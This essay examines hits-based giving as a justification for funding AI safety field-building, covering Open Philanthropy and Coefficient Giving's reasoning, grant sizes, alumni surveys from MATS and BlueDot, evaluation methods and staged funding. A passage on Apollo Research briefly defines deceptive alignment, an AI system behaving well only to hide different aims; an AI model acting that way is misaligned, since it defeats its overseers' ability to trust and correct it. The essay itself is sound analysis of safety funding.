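# Hits-based giving as a justification for speculative AI safety field-building grants

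## What hits-based giving is and how it came to support AI safety programs

In hits-based giving, a donor funds many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few "hits" to account for most of the good done. A hit is a grant that does many times more good than a typical one. Holden Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety, the work of reducing the risks from advanced AI systems.

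Some of its AI safety money goes to research and some to field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety, training them or starting organizations for them. The results of field-building are hard to foresee. A student reading group may produce nothing, or one of its members may start an important research organization years later. Hits-based reasoning could justify funding such groups anyway, but only if several further things are true in this field. Field-building has to be capable of producing hits, the people it brings in have to do useful work, and failures have to do little harm beyond the loss of the grant. Funders also need some ability to tell good grants from bad ones and some way of answering for their choices.

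### The 2016 argument

The reasoning starts from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares only about expected value should find the two equally promising. A less likely success would have to be larger, so at a 1% chance the risky grant would need to prevent 50,000 deaths to have the same expected value.

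Karnofsky acknowledges that the example is simpler than real grantmaking. It assumes that a failed grant accomplishes nothing, but if a grant could do damage, that possible harm would lower its expected value. The example also leaves out how many grants the funder makes. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that ten grants all fail (0.9 to the tenth power) and about a 0.5% chance that fifty do. AI safety grants are probably not independent, because many would fail together if the field were working on the wrong problems.

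Karnofsky's main evidence that risky grants can do well overall is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was, on one historian's account, the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict, and these projects changed the legal profession. Karnofsky thinks a portfolio with one such success and many similar failures would still have done very well per dollar.

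He concedes that his examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes, but replies that they come from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. That helps somewhat, but without a count of the failures, the cases show that hits happen but not how often. He also chose them for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. Only the legal movement looks much like field-building; the other two were scientific research.

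One of Karnofsky's other two grounds is that a philanthropist can back an idea that is unproven or will take decades to matter. Governments and companies usually have more money, but they have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. The other ground is that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where investors put money into many young companies and make most of their profit from a few. For this comparison he cites *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the startup investor Paul Graham.

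The comparison with venture capital is weak on feedback, because an investor eventually sees a return or a loss, while a grantmaker may not get such a clear result. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in a late-2025 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the potential upside of hits-based opportunities can more than make up for "the lack of learning and adjustment over time".

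### What a funder may give up, and what it still owes

Karnofsky tests any rule of good grantmaking by asking whether it would have ruled out the biggest hits imaginable, and several sensible rules fail this test. A funder who insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for. Deferring to experts has the same effect, though he would consider it a bad sign if no expert agreed with a grant. He is also willing to enter controversies and to look overconfident to outsiders.

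He does not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He worries that staff who think ahead to the public write-up will avoid good grants that are hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents, which other people later adapted for the public. He gave potential risks from advanced AI as one example of a subject the funder had thought about too much to document everything.

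The most contentious item concerns conflicts of interest. Karnofsky wrote that he was friends with, and lived with, people who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. He argued that if a few projects account for most of the impact, a funder that refuses ideas from the people who best share its values could miss some of those projects. He wanted staff to tell decision-makers about such ties and seek views from colleagues without them. Staff might still then recommend a grant that their friends liked and few others did.

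Taken alone, this list would justify almost any grant, and Karnofsky himself asks whether the funder should just back whatever excites it. He answers that a funder free of the ordinary rules needs unusually deep knowledge. A program officer should know a field's issues, literature and people well, or have a high-trust relationship with someone who does. A small number of people should make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but unremarkable. They should ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its aims, and how much damage it would do if it were misguided. Open Philanthropy was to publicly state its doubts and the premises behind a decision, even when the write-up would not persuade anyone. Karnofsky also ruled out using deception or coercion to advance a contrarian idea.

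Hits-based giving depends on selecting long shots that are worth their price, so it is quite different from funding at random. It also differs from seeking risk for its own sake. Someone who did that might choose a 10% chance of preventing 4,000 deaths over the certainty of preventing 500. Karnofsky's rule forbids that choice because the gamble would prevent only 400 deaths on average. He describes Open Philanthropy as having no fundamental preference between safe and risky grants. In its report on 2023, Open Philanthropy likewise described its grantmaking as a mix of hits-based and evidence-based opportunities.

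Most of these safeguards are hard to see from outside, so a well-informed funder with an unpopular idea and an overconfident funder can look the same for years. Karnofsky accepts this, and also says that the risk of actually being overconfident is real.

### The restatement of 2025

A shorter account, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, repeats the two $1 million grants and the three grounds, and adds that risky opportunities are often neglected because they seem strange or uncertain. It dates from late 2025; Jeremy Klemin listed it among the funder's new explainers in the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* of 19 December 2025.

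The newer account is more cautious in tone than Karnofsky's from 2016. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail, and was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failing. The newer account describes a portfolio that depends less on its hits: some grants achieve nothing, many do about as well as expected, and a few successes produce a disproportionate share of the good.

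Coefficient Giving also gives a reason for preferring safer grants that the earlier essay does not. Its staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they note that failed bets can have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to choose the lower-risk option, even when the riskier one has a higher estimated value. In Karnofsky's example, if a funder puts the chance of success at 10% and the true figure is 5%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one. An error of five percentage points would not be unusual for a new project on which nobody has data.

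Coefficient Giving's demands on grantees and staff are also more specific. It says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", looks for strong track records, and does not fund a project if it cannot tell what success would look like. Its grant investigators forecast the odds of success, track those forecasts over time, and use a funding bar, the lowest expected return per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Field-building programs can meet the demand for legible outputs fairly easily, for example by counting a fellowship's participants and the papers they write. It is much harder to tell whether those people reduce the risks from AI.

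The new version has no equivalent of Karnofsky's passages on conflicts of interest and on justifying grants in writing. Among its historical examples, the polio vaccine replaces the conservative legal movement. Coefficient Giving's examples of its own hits are David Baker's protein-design laboratory, the movement to allow more housing construction, and corporate campaigns for farm animals. None of the examples is AI safety field-building, but the housing and animal ones involve building up advocacy groups, so the funder clearly thinks that movement-building can produce hits.

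Berger comes closer to making that connection. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he recalls that very few people were thinking deeply about the risks of advanced AI in 2015, and that his organization funded research centers and training programs without knowing whether they would work. He names MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for several months of funded research, as an early bet that succeeded. But he describes this work as field-building and mentions hits-based giving separately, when he discusses grants to reduce global catastrophic risks.

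### The grants and the money

Coefficient Giving calls this work capacity-building. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* applies the term to projects that bring new people into the field, support those already there, or contribute to public discussion of AI and its effects. The category is therefore a little wider than training and recruitment, and could include a documentary.

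The most familiar kind of grant funds training and mentorship programs, such as MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's in-person bootcamps. Others pay for conferences and retreats, university and local groups, career advice, or shared offices. Grant sizes vary widely. Open Philanthropy recommended about $866,000 for fellowships at Pivotal Research, which guides students through research on global catastrophic risks, while a $62,000 grant paid for updating and teaching two courses on existential risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

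The team behind most of these grants has grown quickly. Claire Zabel, in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021 and more than $65 million so far in 2022. Asya Bergal, who joined the team in 2021, wrote in March 2026 that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. That was very roughly 15% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year. By March 2026 the team had 11 staff, a third of the funder's grantmaking capacity on AI.

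These figures include spending on more than AI safety. Zabel's team aimed to increase the number of people working on longtermist projects, which are meant to protect or improve the far future, and it also supported effective altruism more broadly. In 2022 she still listed AI-specific recruitment among the things the team might later spend tens of millions more on. Bergal describes the present team as mostly focused on AI, though its remit includes other global catastrophes. Spending on AI safety field-building probably grew faster than the totals, which rose ninefold, but the totals don't show how much faster.

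Zabel writes that she at first spent much of her time evaluating whether projects cleared the funding bar. By 2022 she had concluded that most of the projects she wanted to fund would clear it. Her team's research suggested that earlier grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, and the money available had risen a lot. Because more evaluation was unlikely to change a decision, the team shifted its time toward creating opportunities, such as scholarships and open calls for proposals, and began to put saving skilled people's time ahead of saving money.

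One mistake she listed was asking grantees for too much information for too long. She also wished she had pushed harder for bets with a high expected value when there was very little evidence. She said she hesitated partly because she worried about her reputation if uncertain grants went badly. This is very close to the bias Karnofsky had warned about six years earlier, though she does not use the term "hits-based giving".

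Zabel also thought that, among grants above the bar, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. That is a grantmaker's impression. If the gap were exactly tenfold, each tenth of the portfolio received the same amount of money, and good per dollar rose by the same proportion from each tenth to the next, the top tenth would do about a quarter of the good. The gap would have to be much wider for a few grants to do most of it.

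### Who calls it hits-based giving

The funders that apply the term directly to AI safety grants are mostly small. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, averaging a little over $40,000 each. In a question-and-answer session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), one of its managers used the phrase "hits-based giving approach" to explain why the fund set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. The fund would back projects that were likely to fail, but would not keep funding one that was clearly not working. The manager also saw particular value in a funder that tolerates risk, since most employers do not. In the manager's view, employers often pass over promising but unpredictable candidates because firing people harms morale, and a grant gives such candidates time to produce work to show employers.

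Hits-based giving has continued despite the Long-Term Future Fund's closure. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that some of its managers planned to continue through the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists hits-based giving among its criteria. ARM Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, but notes that a bad grant can do active harm, whereas a failed startup usually loses its investor no more than the investment. Its managers therefore try to screen out work that might speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. As the Long-Term Future Fund closed, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, whose scope includes field-building. EA Funds expects most grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest, and it suggests that donors who reject this approach may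 have good reason to give elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving, which spends far more, names hits-based giving as a general approach, but Bergal justifies her team's grants on other grounds. She reasons that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to take up important work may nearly double their own lifetime impact. She adds that easy-to-run programs "reliably influence people's career trajectories", citing among other things a 2023 survey of people's careers. This is closer to a claim about steady returns than about rare hits, and on those terms a program could be worth its cost even if none of its participants did anything extraordinary.

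## Why training programs and new organizations might bring rare, large successes

Most of the good that a field-building grant does comes later, through the people it reaches. The case for expecting hits from such grants has three premises:

1. Programs lead some people to take up AI safety work who would otherwise have done something else, or would have started later.
2. A few of those people go on to do work of very great value.
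3. That work is worth more than the cost of all the grants together, including the ones that achieved nothing.

Bergal's case for steady returns depends mainly on the first premise, but hits-based giving also depends on a few careers being worth far more than the rest.

### The multiplier argument

Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field nearly doubles their own impact, because the field gains a whole career and the recruiter spends only a small part of theirs on recruiting. This reasoning is often called the multiplier argument, and Asya Bergal calls it the naive case for field-building.

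She says the result depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. Recruiting can still be worthwhile if the recruiter's own work would have been better than the recruit's, or if persuasion is difficult. Six months is one-eightieth of a forty-year career, so if the two people would do equally good work, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in eighty. The attempt needs a much higher chance of success if its counterfactual effect is small, meaning that most of the recruit's work would have happened without it. If the friend would have joined the field two years later anyway, success adds two years of work instead of forty, and the chance must be above one in four.

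Claire Zabel wrote in 2022 that good research can attract newcomers as effectively as programs designed to recruit them, because a new idea gives other people questions to work on and a new organization creates jobs for people who aren't ready to found one. Bergal accepts that direct work has some of this effect and says she has no rigorous way to compare it with field-building. Her intuition is that many of the people research and policy organizations are now hiring could found or help lead a top field-building organization, and would do more good there.

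Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research lab Redwood Research, about this. He said he didn't know how many of those people had the ability, but that any who did should strongly consider it. He also thought it very unclear whether Redwood or MATS had found the better way to increase technical safety research, though he considered MATS at least competitive.

Even if the multiplier argument is right, recruiting one equally able person adds only one more career of the same value, and that doubling is too small to count as a hit. To do many times more good than that, a program has to reach many people at low cost or bring in someone whose work turns out to be exceptional.

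### What brought people into the field

Bergal's main evidence that programs change careers comes from two surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. For each, the team asked at least a hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organizations, and promising people just starting out. In one question, the team asked them to name the four most important influences, without suggesting any.

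In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours with 20% and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx with 12%. Only six people (2%) named MATS, which was then very new. Reading also mattered, since 11% named the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. No single AI safety course or bootcamp was named as often.

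The 60% figure is impressive because the question was so open that some people gave answers like "my partner". But the survey reached only people who were already in the field or close to it. Suppose one program had 40 participants and another had 1,000, and 20 from each went on to work in AI safety. The two programs would look equally successful in the survey. Without a count of the participants who didn't stay in the field, nobody can calculate a success rate per participant, let alone per dollar. University groups may have come first because they are unusually effective or because they reach a lot of students.

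The survey also measured influence rather than counterfactual effect. Since each person could list four influences, the same career can count toward several programs. A program may also matter a great deal to someone who was already heading into the field. Bergal quotes one grantmaker who received a career grant and a fellowship, and who thinks they "probably would've eventually" ended up in AI governance work "regardless". The programs made this person useful much sooner, which is a benefit, but usually a smaller one than adding a whole career.

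Together, the answers are fairly good evidence that programs matter to people who stay, but they aren't evidence of how much good those people went on to do. The claim about exceptional careers therefore needs other support.

### From a $30,000 stipend to Apollo Research

Bergal also collected the stories of several people whose work she considers highly valuable. Marius Hobbhahn's story looks the most like a hit. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then did a master's in machine learning and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work.

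In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a nine-month stipend of $30,103 to do independent safety research alongside his PhD. He later paused the PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. He came to believe that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only to hide different aims, and that nobody was building tests for it, so he started Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and its *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

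Apollo now evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, its evaluations appear in the system cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. System cards are the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised money from investors to build monitoring products and expected philanthropy to keep paying for some of its research and governance work.

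The stipend was less speculative than this outcome makes it look. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* notes that Hobbhahn already had a good record of publishing safety research online and belonged to a highly selective German scholarship program. He had been preparing for the work for years, so the money probably affected how soon he did it more than whether he did. MATS may deserve more credit than the stipend for the founding of Apollo, and Apollo needed another $3.7 million from Open Philanthropy, over 120 times the stipend. If each funder and program took full credit for Apollo, they would be counting one success several times.

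Still, the stipend could have paid for itself with a small share of the credit. If Apollo has been worth $3 million more than it cost, the stipend needed to be responsible for only about 1% of that. Selection bias is a harder problem. Bergal chose Hobbhahn's story because it ended well, and one good outcome among the Long-Term Future Fund's hundreds of grants is very little evidence about the average.

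### Where the skew lies

Outcomes are skewed when a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. In field-building, the skew could be among grants, programs or participants, and a funder's failure rate depends on which of these it is.

Zabel's estimate of a tenfold gap compares grants that had all cleared the funding bar. If the worst of them were just worth making and the best were ten times better, the portfolio would have a wide spread but no failures. Karnofsky's approach is very different, because he is willing to fund projects that will probably fail.

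In Bergal's experience, programs and events can have a sizable effect on careers without being exceptionally good, whereas books, videos and other content usually have to be very good. If so, programs may differ less in their effects than one would expect, and a funder doesn't have to find the one outstanding bootcamp among dozens of useless ones.

The case that success is highly skewed is strongest for individuals, at least if AI safety resembles other research. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) followed 73 leading biomedical scientists, who had about 10,500 citations each on average. The most-cited scientist had over 117,000, or about 15% of the group's total. An expert panel had already picked these scientists for their promise, so the spread among ordinary beginners could easily be wider, though citations are only a rough measure of value.

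If the skew is mostly among people, funding a large program is less risky than funding one person. If one participant in a hundred will do something exceptional, a stipend for a single person has a 99% chance of missing. A program that trains a hundred people a year has a 63% chance of including at least one such person in its first year, and over 99% within five years. This may be part of why the Long-Term Future Fund, which often paid individuals, spoke of hits, while Bergal, who mostly funds programs, writes about reliable influence, even though both could be describing the same people.

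Funding only the exceptional participants would cost less, but they can be hard to spot. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, applied unsuccessfully to two research organizations before he took part in the program's pilot. He joined the organizing team after sending one of its members a document on how he would improve MATS.

### Failure-tolerant funding in medical research

The biomedical study, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011, tested whether scientists make more breakthroughs when their funder tolerates failure. The 73 scientists had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which appoints people for about five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasted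 three years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended largely on NIH grants. Because the institute picks people who are already doing very well, a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed over time.

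The study's preferred estimate is that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Their output was much the same as the comparison group's for the first few years, and the gap opened only after four or five.

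A hits-based funder would hope to see more flops and many more hits. But Howard Hughes investigators had bigger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. A funder with a fixed budget needs to know about hits per dollar, and the study offers much less evidence on that. The weighting could correct only for differences the researchers could measure, so the institute's panel may have picked people who were about to branch out anyway. The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

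There are also good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to newcomers in AI safety. Universities nominated the Howard Hughes candidates, who already ran their own laboratories, and the selection panel looked for a major paper written without their former mentors. A student who joins a reading group has no such record. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to less talented scientists.

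Howard Hughes investigators also got years of security and detailed criticism from leading scientists, while an AI safety fellowship usually lasts a few months. The Long-Term Future Fund set a higher bar for renewals, which was nearly the opposite of the Howard Hughes program's easy first review. A higher bar limits the money a fund loses on any one person, but a funder that had judged the Howard Hughes investigators after nine months would have seen no benefit.

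Some researchers think the AI safety field lacks this kind of patience. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) argued that job and funding incentives in the field are "biased against research ambition", and thanked people whose risky projects had not worked out. Shlegeris replied that he was glad of some ambitious work but not all of it. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how AI models compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. If he is right, failed projects use up skilled people's time as well as money, and the successes have to make up for both.

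### Recruiting founders

In 2026 Coefficient Giving put much more effort into starting organizations. When it advertised for new grantmakers in May, it expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year. Its later update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. They were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone.

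Staff now start more of this work by deciding which organization the field is missing, instead of by responding to an application. They then look for someone to lead it and help that person get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to free up time for it.

Coefficient Giving is in a hurry partly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, though it says most of its work is worth doing even if that takes longer. A short deadline weakens the multiplier argument for training beginners. If the critical period ends in four years, a student who needs three years of training contributes one year of work, while an experienced engineer can contribute nearly four. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes that people now working at the leading AI companies will start their own projects.

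One commenter on the May advertisement questioned the need for so much searching, and named five existing organizations, including MATS and Apollo, that could make good use of another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that some organizations might have good uses for more money and still fall short of the funding bar, while others might be waiting for someone to have time to review them. The second explanation suggests that searching for founders takes staff time that could go to renewing grants to organizations that already work.

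The public part of the search is Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety organizations that opened in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a network of talent scouts, pitch days, and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The money comes in stages, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million let founders develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months.
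- Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching and growing an organization over 18 to 36 months.
- Scale grants start at $20 million and can exceed $200 million.

A team whose idea is going well can apply for the next stage after only three months.

Funding projects in stages limits losses because the funder can stop before spending most of the money. Suppose ten teams would each need $1 million to test an idea and then $10 million to carry it out, and exactly one would become a hit. Funding all ten in full costs $110 million. If the funder pays for ten tests and then backs only the three most promising teams, it spends $40 million, which saves $70 million if the future hit is among those three. But if the early results predict the hit no better than chance, the three teams have only a 30% chance of including it. The funder would then spend about $133 million per hit on average,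 more than the $110 million needed to fund every team in full.

So the savings depend on early signs that predict later success, and Coefficient Giving warns founders that these are scarce. A nonprofit can't use rising revenue to judge whether its work is succeeding, and even a company's revenue may not reflect its effect on AI risk.

Conditional payments can serve a similar purpose within a single grant. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit started the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety so far. Geoffrey Irving leads the organization, which plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first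 conversation. The amount is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in total, so a great deal depends on whether this one grant succeeds.

Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. If it can't find enough good researchers, Coefficient Giving could keep up to about a third of the money. This is useful protection against a new organization failing to grow, but much less so against mistaken research, because a team could hire well, use a lot of computing power and still work on the wrong ideas.

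## Who the programs bring in and where those people go

The hits-based case for field-building also assumes that recruits do useful safety work and that a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. Programs publish a lot about where their alumni work, but much less about where those people would have worked otherwise.

### What the alumni figures measure

In the 2026 debate over field-building, a defender of MATS said that 78% of its alumni were in safety work. The figure comes from a 2024 MATS survey of people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (preventing an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which is weaker evidence of useful work because no employer had chosen to hire them.

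Only 46% of the alumni answered the survey, so the true share working in safety could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't answer worked in safety, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and an analysis of the 123 responses treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

More recently, MATS has advertised that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. In a later advertisement, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. These founders may matter more to a funder hoping for hits than the share of alumni working in the field.

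In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact tried to distinguish people who entered AI safety because of its course from those who would have entered anyway. The report covers 342 people accepted in 2022, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. BlueDot found that by early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working in it without the course.

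Of the participants, 123 (36%) ended up in safety work, but the course brought in only 20 of them, or about 6% of all participants. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, which is £1,200 for each person who ended up in safety work and £7,500 for each person it brought in. Even £7,500 is cheap if these people do useful work for years, though that figure excludes the participants' own time.

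The count of 20 could be too high or too low. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some people with no interest in AI safety at the start of that year would probably have found the subject without a course. But some of the 85 may have needed the course to turn a vague plan into a job. BlueDot also reports that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner. If it saved each of them six months, it added about 42 years of work, slightly more than the 20 would do in two years.

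A program can have a high placement rate because it selects people who were already going to enter the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. She adds that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

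Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked 17 training programs. None had published results for a comparison group, and those that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' answers. MATS, for example, reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure combines people with very different levels of confidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to speed people up. Of its alumni, 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

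### Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, called a regression discontinuity design, that uses data programs already hold. A program scores its applicants and accepts those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar, so a large difference in their later careers likely comes from the program. If 60% of the narrowly accepted applicants worked in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45% of the narrowly rejected, the program's effect on these applicants would be only about 15 percentage points, despite the 60% placement rate.

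Comparing accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed out works best when selection near the cutoff is close to chance, as it may well be at MATS. An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program, about 120 got offers and 63 were waitlisted. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors rated only the people who got in, which probably makes applications look less informative than they are, but the waiting list is still an obvious comparison group.

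Sixty-three people is a small group, though. If about half of them ended up in safety work, a comparison with 63 accepted fellows would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, which is larger than the effect in the example. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programs. Another problem is that some rejected applicants will have joined other programs, so the comparison would partly measure one program's advantage over another.

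A bigger limitation for hits-based giving is that the method measures the effect on people near the cutoff, while the hits may come from people far above it. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps of about 15 people are mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. If one person's career will be worth 100 ordinary ones, raising that person's chance of entering the field by two percentage points does as much good as raising four ordinary applicants' chances by 50 points each.

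Kidd objected to a separate suggestion in the same discussion that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants. He said that mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows and are hard to replace, and that a weaker cohort would waste their time. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but not to studying past applicants, which would not change who gets in. MATS does want better evidence. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes the program's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will estimate, among other things, the value of one more fellow or mentor.

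### Mentors, jobs and faster AI

A program can change people's careers and still add little if employers have no room for them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Even organizations with money to hire chose people who needed little supervision. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programs in 2026. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and had started to doubt that their work would make a difference.

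If there are 100 junior openings and 300 capable candidates, training another 50 people mostly changes who gets the jobs. Employers may get somewhat better staff, and a fellowship lets them see how someone works before making an offer, but these benefits are worth much less than adding another person to the field. The shortage of openings also makes alumni who become mentors or start organizations more valuable, because they create places for others. This is a good reason for Coefficient Giving to look for founders instead of paying to train many more beginners.

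Fellows often work on whatever their mentors study. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams of four programs, including MATS and Pivotal, and sorts them by theme. Garg thinks of each project as a bet, and bets on the same research topic are likely to fail together. Mechanistic interpretability was already a common interest among the MATS alumni continuing with research in 2024, and Buck Shlegeris doubts that work on it has been good for the field. In the earlier example of a program that trains a hundred people a year, the 63% chance of including someone exceptional falls to about 40% if half of them work on a mistaken approach.

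AI may also reduce the value of new researchers. One participant in the 2026 debate guessed that about half the people who start on AI safety in the next year would never match AI systems at research, and favored already putting less into recruiting beginners. The people MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They also reported that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools, because junior engineers often accept badly designed code.

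One reply was that research is only a small part of how people in AI safety make a difference. The person who had made the guess agreed that it applied much less to policy and communications. Others pointed out that training can be quick, and that many recruits, even some university students, do useful work within a year. These are good reasons to favor short programs and to recruit for policy as well as research, but they are much weaker support for programs aimed at high school students, who usually need longer. If half of BlueDot's 20 extra recruits did no useful work, the cost per useful person would double to £15,000, which is still less than a year's salary for most researchers, though the mentors' time would be harder to replace than the money.

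### When a failed grant does damage

Suppose the risky grant in Karnofsky's example has a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives, a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, and an 80% chance of no effect. The expected value is 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 0, so the funder would spend $1 million for no expected benefit. If the chance of harm is only 5%, the expected value is 250 lives, half that of the safe grant.

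Asya Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency founder and major effective altruism donor who went to prison for fraud, as a substantial negative. Her best guess is that the good has still far outweighed the harm.

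Open Philanthropy decided to stop paying undergraduates to organize student groups part-time from the end of 2024, partly because it worried that the stipends would put people off. Other student groups rarely paid their organizers, so organizers who were already presenting unconventional ideas would have had to defend their stipends as well. Open Philanthropy kept paying for AI safety groups' expenses, graduate organizers and people who worked full-time on student programs. It said the decision was difficult because the stipends were useful, and that it had not changed its mind about the value of student groups.

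Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. A commenter replied that a student group exists to attract people, so a stipend that puts them off makes the group less effective. That reply is sound if many students do mind. Another commenter worried that without stipends, students who need to earn money could no longer organize groups, which would also limit who enters the field.

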